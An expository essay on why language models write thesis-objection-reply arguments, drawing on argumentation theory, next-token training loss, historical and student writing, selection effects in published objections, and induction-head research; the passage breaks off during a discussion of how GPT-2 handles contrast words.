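# Why language models write objections followed by replies, and what such text is evidence of

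## What argumentative form is, and what a next-token predictor learns

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it, one small piece after another. When a user asks one whether eating meat is wrong, or whether a drug trial shows what its designers hoped, it often answers with a short essay that gives a view, some reasons, an objection that opens with "one might object that", and a reply. Philosophers and scientists have long written this way, and language models learn from their writing. A model could learn the form of an argument without learning to judge one, in which case a well-placed objection with a confident reply would be very little evidence about whether the view is true. It could also learn both. Finding out which is the case requires a fairly exact account of what the form is and what the training rewards.

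### Moves, objections and replies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. Longer arguments consist of moves, which are stretches of text that each have one function. The thesis is the claim the writer defends, and the support is the writer's reasons for it. An objection is a reason to reject the thesis or distrust its support, and a reply answers an objection. In a concession, the writer grants that an objection is wholly or partly right. A text's argumentative form is the kinds of move it contains and their order. Any text with such a form is argument-shaped, even if its argument is bad.

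Philosophers disagree about whether objections and replies are part of an argument or an optional extra, and Finocchiaro's *Dialectics, Evaluation, and Argument* sets out the positions. The usual textbook definition mentions only premises and a conclusion. Ralph Johnson adds a "dialectical tier", in which the arguer deals with objections and rival views, and treats it as part of any proper argument. Finocchiaro once went further and defined an argument as a defence of its conclusion against objections. Alan Turing's 1950 paper on thinking machines fits that definition well, because it makes its case mainly by criticising nine objections. The text at issue with language models is what Chris Reed and Derek Long call a persuasive monologue, in which a single writer builds a case and chooses both the counterarguments and the replies that defeat them.

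An objection can target an argument's conclusion, its premises, or the inference between them. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock imagines someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then reports that not all swans are white. His report is a rebutting defeater, a reason to deny the conclusion. Next Simon, who is reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. Pollock calls this an undercutting defeater because it attacks the connection between Herbert's saying something and its being true. It gives no reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* also lists attacks on premises. Evidence that Herbert never made the report would be one.

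Replies also differ in kind. Take the thesis that lying is wrong because it leaves people to make decisions on bad information, and the objection that novelists lie on every page without wronging their readers. (This is a rebutting objection, a counterexample to the conclusion. An undercutting objection would be that an honest mistake leaves people with the same bad information, and nobody thinks an honest mistake is wrong.) A defender can deny the objection and argue that novelists do wrong their readers, who come away from historical novels believing false history. A defender can also distinguish saying something false from presenting it as true, and point out that novelists don't present their stories as true. Or the defender can concede the objection and narrow the thesis, so that lying is wrong only when the hearer has a decision to make. The narrowed thesis is weaker than the original,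 but a hurried reader may not notice, because the text ends by affirming a thesis whether or not the defender has conceded anything.

### Reinstatement, and what the diagram leaves out

In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung (1995) reduces argumentation to points and arrows. The points are arguments, and an arrow from one to another means that the first attacks the second. Dung calls this an argumentation framework. In *Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory*, Young (2018) calls the case with three arguments in which B attacks A and C attacks B "simple reinstatement", and reads it as a conversation in which one speaker claims A, another answers with B, and the first replies with C.

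To decide which of the three arguments a reasonable person should accept, Dung counts an argument as acceptable, relative to a set S, if for every argument that attacks it, some member of S attacks that attacker. The procedure starts with the empty set. Nothing attacks C, so C is acceptable and is added first. C then reinstates A by attacking A's only attacker, B, so A is added too. B is never added, because nothing attacks C. The procedure stops at {A, C}, which Dung calls the grounded extension. In Pollock's story, A is the belief about white swans, B is Herbert's report and C is Simon's remark. A and B contradict each other there, so strictly each attacks the other, but the result is the same once C is included. Without C, the grounded extension is empty, because A and B attack each other and nothing else attacks either of them. For such a case, where one reliable person says that it is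 raining and another says that it isn't, Pollock advises believing neither.

Dung offers the theory as an account of an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", and the saying describes the calculation fairly well. If a fourth argument, D, attacks C, then D and B stand and A falls. Whether A stands depends on where the exchange stops, and in a persuasive monologue the writer decides where it stops.

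Some logicians doubt that A should be reinstated, even when every attack is real. Prakken's *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning* discusses an example from John Horty with three arguments: Tweety flies because it is a bird, Tweety does not fly because it is a penguin, and Tweety flies because it is a magic penguin. The third argument defeats the second, so the first is reinstated, even though being a bird is not why Tweety flies. Prakken accepts reinstatement and blames Horty's formalization of the example, which omits the argument that penguins are exceptions to the rule about birds. On either view, a writer can defeat an objection and still have a bad reason for a true thesis.

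There is a more basic gap between the diagram and a page of prose. Dung deliberately ignores what is inside an argument, and Young contrasts this with theories that ask whether the individual arguments are valid or plausible. In the theory, the arrows are given. On the page, a reader gets only a sentence that purports to attack another sentence. Consider this text:

> Lying is wrong because it leaves people to make decisions on bad information. Someone may object that novelists lie on every page and do their readers no wrong. But saying something false is different from presenting it as true, which lying requires and novelists don't do.

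Now change the distinction and leave the rest alone:

> But this overlooks the distinction between writing something false and saying it aloud. Lying requires saying it aloud, and novelists only write it.

The two replies both draw real distinctions, and they make the same moves in the same order and in nearly the same words. A diagram would give each reply the same arrow, from C to B. But a drug company that prints a dose it knows to be false on a bottle is lying, even though nobody has said anything aloud. Lying therefore does not require speech, so the reply about speech fails to answer the objection. The example does not undermine the other reply, because the company presented the dose as true. Recognizing this difference requires knowing something about lying, since the two replies have the same form. A text can therefore contain all the nodes and arrows of a reinstated thesis even if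 none of its attacks succeeds.

The bad reply lacks soundness. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Most arguments outside mathematics are meant to meet a weaker standard than validity, so a looser sense of "sound" suits them better. In this sense, a sound argument has true premises that support its conclusion, and a sound reply actually answers its objection.

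People often write arguments that have the form of a good argument but aren't sound, which is one explanation of why fallacies work. Most fallacious arguments have reasonable counterparts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in its entry on argument, and people have trouble telling the two apart. Simon's remark about Herbert, for example, is a personal attack. It is a good argument against a witness whose competence is the only reason to believe him, but it would be worthless against someone whose proof anyone can check line by line.

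### What the training rewards

A language model handles text as tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary and are typically words or parts of words. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "learning", which can be a single token but more often splits into "learn" and "-ing". It reports that Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text. At each point in a text, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, conditional on the text so far. The word "distinction" should be fairly probable after "but this overlooks a" and very improbable after "add a pinch of". The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities.

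Training adjusts the numbers inside the model so as to reduce a penalty, the loss. For a text of n tokens it is

loss = −(1/n) × the sum, over all n tokens, of log p(next token | text so far)

Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01. With natural logarithms, the penalties are 0.11, 0.69 and 4.61, and the loss is their average, 1.80. Most of the loss comes from the third token. A next-token predictor is a model trained to reduce this loss over a huge body of text.

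The loss formula contains no term for truth. It measures how much probability a model gives to the tokens that people wrote in its training text. If a philosopher published the bad reply about speech and print, a model lowers its loss on that page by giving the bad reply more probability. Truth can still indirectly affect what a model learns, wherever true continuations are more common than false ones or follow a more regular pattern.

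Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, show that next-token prediction can teach a model much more than surface form. They study recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformers behind most current models. They prove that minimising the loss, at a suitable model size, produces a network whose output, over a window of k tokens, no checker below a given size can reliably tell from the training text. If the training text consists of correct derivations, and a small network can check them, the model's derivations will almost always be correct too. But the guarantee is only that the output resembles the training text, so if that text contains both sound and unsound replies, a perfect imitation will contain them in the same proportions. The theorem also covers only checks that a small network can carry out, and nobody knows whether checking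 a philosophical reply is one of them.

Cao and Vempala give another example that bears on arguments. Someone who picks primes and multiplies them can easily write a sentence stating the prime factors of the very large result, but a predictor that sees the result first will find that sentence very hard to complete. Something similar may hold in philosophy, where an author can find the reply first and then word the objection to suit it, even though the objection comes first on the page.

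To write new text, a program repeatedly picks a token using the model's probabilities and adds it to the text. It can always pick the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature allows choices between these two. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 squares them and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (Trauger and Tewari, 2025) proves that plain random drawing reproduces the true distribution of text if the model's predictions have converged on it. For other goals, such as getting an entire sequence exactly right, the paper shows that no fast method is best for every distribution. Random drawing is therefore a good way to produce text like the written record, but it isn't designed to find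 the best reply that the record would support.

### The stages of training

Everything so far describes pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, which produces a base model. A base model continues text but does little on command. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, calls this "knowledge without behavior". Developers usually then train the model on demonstrations, which pair a request with a good answer.

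In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Zeng and colleagues describe a standard assumption, that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an early success of the method, the 2022 system InstructGPT, whose answers people preferred to those of much larger base models. The reward depends on what people like, or what a model predicts they will like, and someone reading quickly may well like the reply about speech and print.

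Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the rater with a program. The model attempts problems in mathematics or code, the program checks the results, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more frequent. Models trained this way usually write out their working, called the reasoning trace, before the final answer. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) treats preference scores and verified results as two possible contents of the same reward function, so the method is much the same and the difference is where the score comes from. *What Broke & Why* points out that the method cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. A program also cannot check whether lying requires speech the way it checks a sum, so any improvement in philosophical replies from this stage has to carry over from mathematics and code.

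### Three things a model might acquire

A model could learn the form of argument, a stock of known arguments, or the ability to tell a sound argument from an unsound one. A model that has learned the form gives high probability to an objection after a thesis and some reasons, and to a reply after the objection. A model that has learned the stock can supply the particular objections and answers that people have already written about lying, free will, or the design of drug trials. The ability to tell sound arguments from unsound ones would have to extend to arguments that nobody has made before.

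Learning the form of an argument, a stock of familiar arguments, or an ability to judge arguments would each lower the loss, though at different places in a text. The form helps to predict a phrase like "but this overlooks a distinction". If the debate is an old one, familiar arguments help to predict the words that follow. In a new debate, where there are no familiar arguments to draw on, an ability to judge would help to predict what authors write, more so for those who argue well than for those who don't.

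The form, the stock and the ability are hard to tell apart in a finished essay. A model that had only the form could write either of the replies about novelists. A model that also had the stock would tend to write the better reply, if that is the one in the books, and would look like a good judge of arguments until somebody raised a case the books don't cover. An experimenter needs arguments that are missing from the written record to separate the stock from the ability. Separating the ability from the form requires pairs like the two replies above, which match in form but differ in soundness.

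## How regularly objections and replies appear in philosophical and scientific writing

Learning the form of an argument lowers a model's loss only if the form is regular, so expecting a reply after an objection helps more when authors nearly always supply one. Some philosophers have almost always followed objections with replies. Other writers do so much less consistently, and students often leave out objections altogether.

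### Aquinas and Descartes

Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologica*, a thirteenth-century textbook for beginners in theology, consists of roughly three thousand short articles. Each is on a yes-or-no question, and nearly all have the same layout. Aquinas first lists numbered objections, which are arguments for the answer he will reject. He then cites something on the other side, usually scripture or another authority, in a passage that starts "On the contrary". Next he gives his own view, starting with "I answer that", and he finishes with numbered replies to the objections.

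In the article "Whether God exists?", Aquinas opens with two objections to God's existence. The first is that if either of two contraries were infinite, it would destroy the other. God is supposed to be infinite goodness, so if God existed there would be no evil, but there is. The second is that nature and human reason or will already account for everything we see, so there is no need to suppose that God exists. Aquinas then quotes God's words in Exodus, "I am Who am", under "On the contrary", and gives five arguments for God's existence under "I answer that". He replies to the first objection, following Augustine, that God permits evil in order to bring good out of it. He replies to the second that nature and human will themselves depend on a first cause.

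Aquinas chose strong objections. Many philosophers still think the existence of evil is the best argument for atheism. His reply to it, only a few lines long, suggests why God might permit some evils but doesn't show that every evil leads to some good. The reply about explanation depends on the five arguments, so anyone who rejects those has little reason to accept it.

Unlike Aquinas, who chose which objections to include, René Descartes let other people choose. Before publishing the *Meditations* in 1641, he had his friend Marin Mersenne send the manuscript to critics, and he printed six sets of their objections with his replies. A seventh set followed in 1642. One of the critics, Antoine Arnauld, accused Descartes of arguing in a circle by claiming that we can trust what we perceive clearly and distinctly because God exists, but that we know God exists only because we perceive it clearly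 and distinctly. Descartes replied that we need God's guarantee for things we remember having perceived clearly, not for what we are perceiving clearly now. Scholars still disagree about whether this reply succeeds.

Descartes let others write the objections, but each exchange in the *Meditations* ends with his reply. Pierre Gassendi, who wrote the fifth set of objections, disliked the replies so much that he published a book answering them in 1644. Someone who reads only the *Meditations* doesn't see those answers. As in Dung's diagrams, the result depends on where the exchange stops.

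### Journal papers and peer review

A modern philosophy paper usually includes objections from an imaginary critic, introduced with phrases like "one might object". Sometimes a referee actually raised the objection, and the author had to address it before the journal would accept the paper. The author didn't choose that objection, but the paper might not have been published if the author had had no reply.

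In science, much of this exchange happens outside the paper. Reviewers send a list of comments and the authors answer them one at a time, which produces a document that looks like the end of an article by Aquinas. Many journals keep these documents private, but under its original model *eLife* published the reviews and the authors' responses online beside each accepted paper. It did not publish the reviews that led it to reject a paper. In 2023 *eLife* stopped making accept-or-reject decisions after review, so its newer published reviews include some that the authors never satisfied.

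Researchers seldom dispute each other's work openly in published papers. Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, searched millions of articles for sentences that cite another paper and contain a phrase signalling disagreement. Such sentences were rare overall, most common in the social sciences and humanities, and least common in mathematics and computer science. A search for phrases will miss quieter disagreement, as when a paper reports a different value for the same quantity without mentioning the difference, but then the text contains no objection for a next-token predictor to imitate.

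### How students learn the form

Teachers also ask for the pattern directly. Smithson and Zweber (2024), in *Reviving the Philosophical Dialogue with Large Language Models*, give an example of what they call the classic "argument/objection/response" essay prompt. Students must present the causal exclusion argument against dualism, then the strongest dualist response, and then a response on behalf of the physicalist. (Dualists think that the mind is not physical. The causal exclusion argument is, roughly, that physical causes already explain everything our bodies do, so a non-physical mind would have nothing left to cause.) Because the prompt fixes this order, even a student who finds the dualist more convincing has to finish with the physicalist's response.

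Smithson and Zweber think that such essays teach valuable skills, above all following one line of argument in depth instead of listing every consideration, but that students can write them without using those skills. One of their imagined students copies the structure of a sample paper and puts in her own examples. Another writes down the first objection and the first rebuttal that come to mind. Both papers could be good. Smithson and Zweber appeal to teachers' experience, not data, but if they are right, some of the arguments that people have written also come from authors who never weighed them.

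In his guide to writing philosophy papers, which teachers often assign, James Pryor tells students to raise objections to their own thesis and to concentrate on the strongest ones. He lets them leave a problem unsolved if they admit it. Gerald Graff and Cathy Birkenstein's textbook *They Say / I Say* provides fill-in-the-blank sentences for introducing a sceptic's objection and for answering it. These templates are almost pure argumentative form, since they contain the words that mark an objection or a reply but students have to supply the argument itself.

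### Counting the moves

The best counts come from student essays. Stab and Gurevych (2016), in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays*, collected 402 essays from an online forum where students post their writing for feedback, often while preparing for English tests. Annotators marked each claim as for or against the author's position and linked each reason to the one statement it supports or attacks. To illustrate the scheme, Stab and Gurevych wrote a sample essay in favour of cloning. In one paragraph, "Admittedly" introduces the objection that armies could misuse cloning, for instance to create obedient soldiers, and "However" introduces the reply that misuse is unlikely because people everywhere share the same moral values.

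*Recognizing the Absence of Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Essays* (2016), a second paper on the same essays, counts how many contain any opposing argument.

| What Stab and Gurevych counted | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims against the author's position | 278 of 1,506 | 18.5% |
| Links that are attacks | 219 of 3,832 | 5.7% |
| Arguments that contain an attack | 140 of 1,130 | 12.4% |
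| Essays with no opposing argument | 251 of 402 | 62.4% |

So most of these students never mention the other side, and those who do don't always answer it. Each attack has a single target, so the 219 attacks can reach at most 219 of the 278 opposing claims, which leaves at least 59 (about a fifth) with no direct attack on them. Some of these students may be conceding an objection without answering it, as the sample essay does when its conclusion grants that cloning carries a risk of military misuse and then restates that it benefits humanity.

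Professional writers address the other side much more often than college students do. *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation* (Wolfe and Britt, 2008) describes the pair's earlier analysis of 35 published essays. Points from the other side appeared in 93% of the long essays, which a newspaper columnist had selected as the best of their kind, in all of the *USA Today* editorials, and in 70% of the shorter pieces that the newspaper printed in opposition. The writers usually raised these points to rebut them. Among the college students in Wolfe and Britt's studies, between half and two thirds left the other side out.

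Instructions seem to have a large effect on whether writers include objections. Stab and Gurevych compare their essays with a set of 112 short German texts collected by Andreas Peldszus and Manfred Stede, in which 97 of the arguments (86.6%) contain an attack. They attribute the high figure to the guidelines the writers had to follow. Guidelines can also determine where the objection goes. Some essay-writing guides recommend putting opposing arguments in the second-last paragraph, and Stab and Gurevych found this advice common enough to build a simple baseline program on it.

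The wording is fairly regular too. For the second paper, Stab and Gurevych tried a crude rule that counts an essay as containing an opposing argument if it includes the word "Admittedly" or the phrase "argue that". The rule classified 71% of the essays correctly, compared with 62% for always guessing that there is no opposing argument. Their best trained classifier reached 76%, and human annotators agreed with each other about 90% of the time. The opposing arguments that the classifier kept missing were introduced without any of the usual phrases. A program can therefore find a fair number of opposing arguments by looking for stock phrases, but it needs some grasp of the content to find the rest.

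None of these figures is about philosophy papers. Moti Mizrahi and Michael Dickinson have searched philosophy journals for words that indicate deductive, inductive and other kinds of argument, but their searches don't show how often philosophers raise objections. Nobody seems to have counted objections and replies in philosophy journals. The claim that philosophers nearly always answer the objections they raise is based on examples and on the experience of people who read a lot of philosophy.

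### How much of this writing models train on

Most developers don't reveal what their models train on. According to *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a dataset paper from Essential AI, this is true even of developers who let anyone download their models, and disclosure is becoming rarer. The available figures come from a few open datasets.

An early one is the Pile, an 825-gibibyte collection that Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) assembled from 22 sources. They included PhilPapers, a database of philosophy publications, because it covers "a wide body of abstract, conceptual discourse". It contributed 2.38 gibibytes, or about 34,000 documents at the average length they report. Each full pass through the collection included the PhilPapers text twice, but it still made up only 0.38% of the training text. Biomedical papers from PubMed Central made up 14.40%, and papers from arXiv, mostly in mathematics,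 computer science and physics, made up 8.96%.

Philosophy makes up a similar share of a newer collection. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) contains about 6.25 million academic papers, of which 27,518 (0.44%) are in philosophy and 2.4 million are in medicine. It includes only papers whose licences permit reuse, though, and philosophers may be less likely than doctors to publish under such licences.

Philosophy can be a small share of a model's training data and still be a lot of text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the 5.93-trillion-token mix that the Allen Institute for AI used to train its open model. Web pages made up 76.1% of the tokens, and academic PDFs made up 13.6%, or 805 billion. If philosophy made up 0.44% of the PDF tokens, the mix would contain about 3.5 billion tokens of it. That is several times the size of the PhilPapers collection in the Pile, though the estimate is rough because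 nobody has published the real proportion.

People also argue on the open web, where objections and replies are less neatly arranged. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens by type of page. Academic writing made up 2.7% of it, comment sections 8.3%, and essays, editorials and similar nonfiction 6.6%. Developers then filter such a corpus for quality, and the proportions vary considerably with the filter. One common filter, which selects pages for educational value, raises academic writing to 9.7% and cuts comment sections to 4.4%. Another, which selects text resembling a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations, raises academic writing to 4.9% and comment sections to 12.4%.

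The difference matters because no one person decides how a comment thread ends. Someone states a view, strangers object, and the person may reply badly or not at all. Training data with many threads will therefore contain plenty of unanswered objections. These categories don't show how many pages contain an objection, or how many contain both an objection and a reply. *Essential-Web* comes closer, with labels for how much reasoning a page contains, but it has no label for objections either.

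### Why stated objections usually lose

An author defending a thesis chooses which objections to print. Suppose she knows of ten and has good replies to six. Her paper has room for three, so she picks three of the six. Her readers see three objections with good replies and don't learn about the four she can't answer. Many papers are like hers, so in philosophy a stated objection is usually followed by a reply that favours the author. Because of this selection effect, the objections in print are not a fair sample of the objections that exist.

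This can happen even when the author is honest. If she can't answer an objection, she may abandon the thesis and never write the paper, or weaken the thesis until she can. She may also think her replies are better than they are. But referees and teachers ask for the strongest objection, and an author who prints only weak ones looks evasive. The objections that appear therefore tend to be ones the author believes she can answer, and these may still be strong, as the problem of evil was for Aquinas.

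Researchers have measured parts of this effect. One measurement is the finding that published essayists usually bring up the other side in order to rebut it, although it covers only 35 essays, none of them academic papers. Wolfe and Britt also ran an experiment in which 86 students researched a proposal to make everyone at their university take two years of mathematics, then wrote an essay for or against it. The students chose web pages from a menu and took notes, so the experimenters could see what each student had read, noted and finally used. The students' notes predicted whether they would ignore the other side in their essays, but the pages they looked up did not. The selection therefore seems to happen when people decide what to keep from their reading. Students told to research both sides used significantly more material from the other side.

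The experiment measured whether essays included opposing points. It did not test whether the included points were the easiest to answer, which is the important part of the selection effect for academic writing. The case for that part is a convincing argument about authors' incentives, but a direct test would need a list of objections that an author knew about and left out. Published peer reviews might provide one, since a researcher could check whether the reviewers' objections missing from the final paper were harder to answer than those it included.

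### Papers in which the objection wins

Some papers exist to make an objection. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper against the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. In one of his examples, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job, and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is true and he has good reason for it, but it isn't knowledge. Gettier gives a second example and ends the paper without offering a reply in defense of the definition.

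Because of the selection effect, a text tends to come out in favour of its author, whether the author is raising an objection or answering one. Gettier's thesis is itself an objection, that the definition fails, and his paper ends with the objection unanswered. The literature that followed fits the same pattern. A philosopher who wants to save the definition presents the coins example as an objection and then replies to it, for instance by adding that a known belief must not rest on a false one. (Smith's rests on the false belief that Jones will get the job.) The next philosopher argues against the repaired definition by describing someone who sees a real barn, and rightly believes that it is a barn, in a district full of convincing fakes. This belief doesn't seem to rest on a false one, but many philosophers would say that it isn't knowledge.

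Plato's *Euthyphro* is one exception. Socrates refutes every definition of piety he hears, and the dialogue ends without one. Such endings are uncommon in journal papers, where authors normally announce a thesis in the abstract and still defend it in the conclusion. A next-token predictor that had learned only that objections fail would mispredict Gettier's paper. It would predict better if it inferred which side the author is on, and a phrase like "I shall argue that" often shows this before the first objection appears.

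## How next-token prediction turns the pattern into new text

A program can write in scholarly form without learning anything. In 2005 three MIT students, Jeremy Stribling, Dan Aguayo and Max Krohn, took a week or two to write SCIgen, which produces nonsensical computer science papers with realistic graphs and citations. A conference with loose standards accepted one of the papers without reviewing it. According to MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*, the publishers IEEE and Springer removed more than 120 papers from their websites after a French researcher traced them to SCIgen.

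SCIgen uses a context-free grammar, which is a list of rules for filling in blanks. Mathgen, a generator of mathematics papers by Nate Eldredge that reuses some of SCIgen's code, works the same way. It starts with a basic template and fills each blank with text that may contain further blanks, until none are left. A small grammar for moral philosophy could look like this:

```
ESSAY     → THESIS  OBJECTION  REPLY
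THESIS    → [practice] is wrong.
OBJECTION → One might object that [practice] is sometimes [quality].
REPLY     → But this overlooks the distinction between [noun] and [noun].
```

With twenty options for each of the five blanks, these four lines can produce 3.2 million essays, each with a thesis, an objection and a reply, in that order. One of them reads: "Lying is wrong. One might object that gardening is sometimes expensive. But this overlooks the distinction between duties and habits." The grammar is context-free in that the options for one blank don't depend on what fills the others. So an objection is relevant to the thesis, and a reply to the objection, only by chance.

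### What the order of moves is worth

A next-token predictor has to get its grammar from its training text, and it will do so only if that lowers the loss. Suppose, purely for illustration, that after an objection the next move is a reply with probability 0.80, another objection with probability 0.15, and something else with probability 0.05. (Nobody has measured the real figures for philosophy.) With logarithms to base 2, the penalties come out in bits, and an outcome with a probability of one half costs one bit. A predictor that has learned these three probabilities pays 0.32 bits when a reply comes next, 2.74 bits when another objection does, and 4.32 bits for anything else. Its average penalty is

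0.80 × 0.32 + 0.15 × 2.74 + 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 0.88 bits

A predictor that treats the three continuations as equally likely always has a loss of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Learning what follows an objection reduces that loss by about 0.70 bits per objection.

How much learning the order reduces the loss depends on the baseline. Suppose 25% of all moves are replies, 15% are objections and 60% are something else. A predictor that uses only these overall frequencies and ignores what came before has an average loss of about 2.05 bits after an objection. This is worse than guessing evenly, because the predictor assigns the highest probability to "something else" when the next move is usually a reply. Learning the order reduces its loss by about 1.16 bits.

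Either way, the reduction in loss is tiny compared with the loss on the words. The probability of a reply is the probability that a reply comes next, multiplied by the probability of its particular words given that it is a reply, so the two losses, measured in bits, add up. If a reply is 60 tokens long and the loss averages 3 bits per token, the total is 180 bits, of which predicting that a reply comes next accounts for 0.32. This might suggest that a model would learn the order of moves last, after everything that contributes more to the loss.

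But the saving recurs at every objection in every subject. At 0.70 bits each, a million objections save 700,000 bits. If 200 texts discuss whether novelists lie, and familiarity with that debate saves 30 bits in each, it would save only 6,000 bits in total. The order of moves also takes little storage, since a table for six kinds of move has only 36 entries. The cue phrases are few, and they work across subjects. "But this overlooks" introduces a reply both in theology and in a dispute about a drug trial, so examples from both subjects change the model in the same direction. Stab and Gurevych's crude rule for student essays had some success with only two such phrases.

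This argument implies that models should learn the form early, but nobody seems to have checked by tracking argumentative moves through training. The nearest evidence concerns grammar. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) studies syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that recur often in a body of text. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" fit the same template while sharing almost no words. The paper follows OLMo-7B, an open model whose developers released copies saved at different points in training. The first copy, saved after 4 billion tokens (well under 1% of the model's training), was already better at predicting text that fits its templates than at predicting other sequences of the same length. Its perplexity (the number of equally likely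 options that would give the same loss) was about 200 for the templates and 500 for the other sequences.

### Copying from earlier in the text

A table of move frequencies would still produce the essay about gardening. To make the reply fit the objection, a predictor has to use the particular words that came before. Most current models are transformers, which do this with components called attention heads. At each token, an attention head gives a weight to every earlier token and brings forward information from those with high weights. A transformer has many heads arranged in layers, and each layer works on the results of the one before.

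An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the head raises the probability of B when A appears again. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each token, which token came before it. The induction head uses this record to find the token that followed A last time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tests for these heads with a sequence of random tokens repeated in the same order. No model can have learned a random sequence in training, so a head that predicts the repeat must be copying from the first occurrence.

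The rule works for any A and B, but it can also produce wrong predictions. Olsson and colleagues show this with the opening of *Harry Potter*. Once a model has induction heads, it gets better at completing "The Dursleys" after seeing the name a few times. But it gets worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before.

Induction heads appear suddenly during training. Olsson and colleagues trained 34 transformers and measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th, which shows how much a model gains from having more preceding text. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, this gain jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, and induction heads formed in the same period. Single-layer models, which normally can't form induction heads, made the jump only after a small design change that allowed them to. Removing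 the heads from small models took away much of the gain. For large models, the evidence is only that the heads and the gain appear together.

Newer work supports the basic account in somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that switching off the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on an artificial prediction task, while switching off as many other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance, so it had another way to do part of the task. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, but only 4 in similar models with a separate component built for copying.

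Copying helps keep a reply on the subject of its objection. If the objection mentions novelists, the reply probably will too, and once the first word of a phrase comes up again, an induction head can supply the rest. Copying also helps with layout. In an article by Aquinas, a model needs very little knowledge of theology to predict "Reply to Objection 2" a paragraph after "Reply to Objection 1".

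### Learning from parallel passages

Writers more often make the same kind of move twice in different words, which exact copying doesn't cover. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked at pairs of phrases within one document that follow a similar pattern, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". They counted two phrases as parallel if training a model for one step on the earlier phrase made it better at predicting the later one.

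Chen and colleagues then damaged the parallel structures by replacing the last token of each later phrase with a random one. They continued training four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, on the damaged text and tested whether the models could still pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The nine tasks were simple ones, such as changing the tense of a verb or reproducing a string of words. Damaging the parallel structures reduced accuracy by 51%, while randomizing the same number of tokens elsewhere reduced it by about 2%. (Accuracy here means the margin over random guessing.)

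Exact repetition was only part of the explanation, because accuracy still fell by 38% when the experimenters left repeated phrases intact and damaged only the looser parallels. The models also became much worse at plain copying, though their training text still had all its repetitions. With further training, they could still learn the tasks about as well as the models whose training text had random damage. They had mainly lost the ability to work out from the prompt what pattern to continue.

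The parallel phrases were on average 343 tokens apart, or a paragraph or two. Objections in many philosophy papers are about that far apart. A model that has learned to use parallels at this range could give a second objection and reply the same structure as the first pair, without any general rule about how philosophers write. This is an extrapolation, because Chen and colleagues didn't test arguments, and their largest model had 1.6 billion parameters, which is very small by today's standards.

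### Contrast and concession

A reply has to count against the objection, or at least read as if it does, so copying "novelists" into it isn't enough. Writers usually signal the opposition with a word like "but" or "however". Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, investigated how GPT-2 medium, with 345 million parameters, handles such words. They gave the model the start of a sentence and two possible endings. The right ending for "Bob is hungry, so" is "he goes to the canteen", and for "Bob is hungry, but" it is "the canteen is closed".

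They first trained the model on the task, and it reached about 80% accuracy. Then they ran it on the "but" version while replacing the signals in some of its internal connections with those from the "so" version. If swapping a connection's signal moved the model toward the canteen ending, that connection helped carry the difference between "so" and "but". About 200 connections, or roughly 0.2% of the total by the paper's figures, were enough to recover around 90% of the model's normal preference for the ending that fits "so". The same number of randomly chosen connections recovered almost nothing. With connections already known to matter for a different task, predicting which of two people a sentence will name next, recovery levelled off at about 50%.

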